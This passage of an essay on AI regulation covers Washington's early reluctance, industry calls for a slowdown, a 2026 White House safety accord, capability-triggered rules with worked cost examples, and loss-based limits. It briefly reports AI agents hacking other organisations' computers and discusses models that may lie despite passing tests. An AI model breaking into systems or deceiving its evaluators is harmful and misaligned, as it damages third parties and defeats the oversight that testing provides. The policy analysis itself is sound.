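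The mood in Washington turned more clearly against early regulation. In December 2024 a bipartisan House group advised Congress not to burden developers without "clear, demonstrable risk". In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that suited it. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had defended OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 as its policy director in 2019.

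### Requests for limits from the companies

Less than a year after Sacks's accusation, the heads of several leading companies were asking for a slowdown. Tangermann (2026), in *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?*, names Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk among those who said AI was advancing too fast to keep safe. Their appeals followed several incidents in which AI agents hacked into other organisations' computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

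On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House, committing them to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

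The order of events gives the ridicule argument some support, since Washington played down the danger while it was hypothetical and acted after AI agents had broken into real computers. But by then the systems had also become much more capable, the evidence had improved, and the companies themselves had asked for action. A government that simply responded to evidence would also have done more in 2026 than in 2024.

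Many people doubt the companies' motives. Tangermann quotes the technology journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, who suspects the largest American firms want to keep smaller rivals from catching up and to save money on research. The writer Cory Doctorow thinks the industry and the press may be exaggerating how dangerous the hacking incidents were. A company that calls its product frighteningly powerful is also advertising it.

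Companies have used fear in this way before. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to convince Americans that his rivals' alternating current was deadly. Unlike Edison, the heads of AI companies are warning about their own products as well as their rivals', which makes their warnings somewhat more credible. The suspicion remains, though, because a general slowdown would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead.

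A self-interested company can still be right about the danger, but the weight of its request for a rule depends on how likely it would be to make the same request if it did not believe in the danger. The request is weak evidence if the rule would hurt its rivals more than itself, because it might then ask for the rule in either case. The request is stronger evidence if the company gives up something valuable, such as the release of its own best model. The promises of autumn 2026 are modest evidence, since signing a voluntary accord requires little of a company until an auditor finds something that it would have to change.

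### Rules that depend on measurements

Several proposals aim to avoid the evidence dilemma by setting rules now that apply only if a model shows a dangerous capability. For example, a government might require extra security only for models that can carry out a cyberattack on their own. If no such model appears, the rule imposes little burden and there is little reason to mock it.

Whether it is better to regulate only the systems that a test flags, or all of them, depends on the test. Suppose that five of 100 systems would each cause harm worth 1,000, and that a rule costs 10 per system and halves the chance of harm. Applying the rule to all 100 systems costs 1,000 and prevents harm worth 2,500 on average, for a net gain of 1,500.

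Now suppose a test costs 1 per system, detects 80% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The regulator applies the rule only to the flagged systems, 13.5 on average. Testing and compliance together cost 235, the rule saves 2,000, and the net gain rises to 1,765. Far fewer harmless systems have to comply. But if the test detects only 60% of the dangerous systems, the net gain falls to 1,275, which is worse than regulating everything. Testing first is better only if the test detects at least about 70% of the dangerous systems.

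The main objection to such triggers is that passing a test cannot prove that a model lacks a capability. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* gives the example of a model that never lies in 100 trials but might still lie in other situations. Even if the trials are typical of real use, a model that lies 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing all 100 without lying. The Centre therefore wants governments to combine tests with other measures, such as legal liability for the harm a model causes.

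Independent testing helps because a builder has reasons to choose easy tests or to publish only the good results. People who cannot tell from a forecaster's record how far to trust a warning can look at the test results instead, provided that the tester publishes them. Getting them published is the main difficulty. METR, for example, depended on Anthropic both for access and for permission to publish its evidence. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may also hesitate to fail it. Governments could require access by law and pay the testers themselves, but they would need staff who understand the newest models, and many of those people work for the companies.

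In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). They would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. Altman quickly backed the idea.

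An advantage of a limit on loss over a test for a particular skill is that nobody has to guess which dangerous skill will come next. Builders can forecast the loss, so they would also know in advance when they were about to cross the limit. But two models with the same loss can differ greatly in capability after post-training. Kaplan objects that the measure is easy to game and that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. They could then keep making their models more capable without breaking their promise to respect the limit.

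Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be. Once someone names a figure, critics can ask why it is not higher, as they did with the thresholds of 2024. If the companies stopped there for a year and nothing bad happened, they still would not know whether the limit had prevented anything. They would learn more by raising the limit in small steps and studying each new model before raising it again, much as OpenAI did when it released GPT-2 one size at a time.
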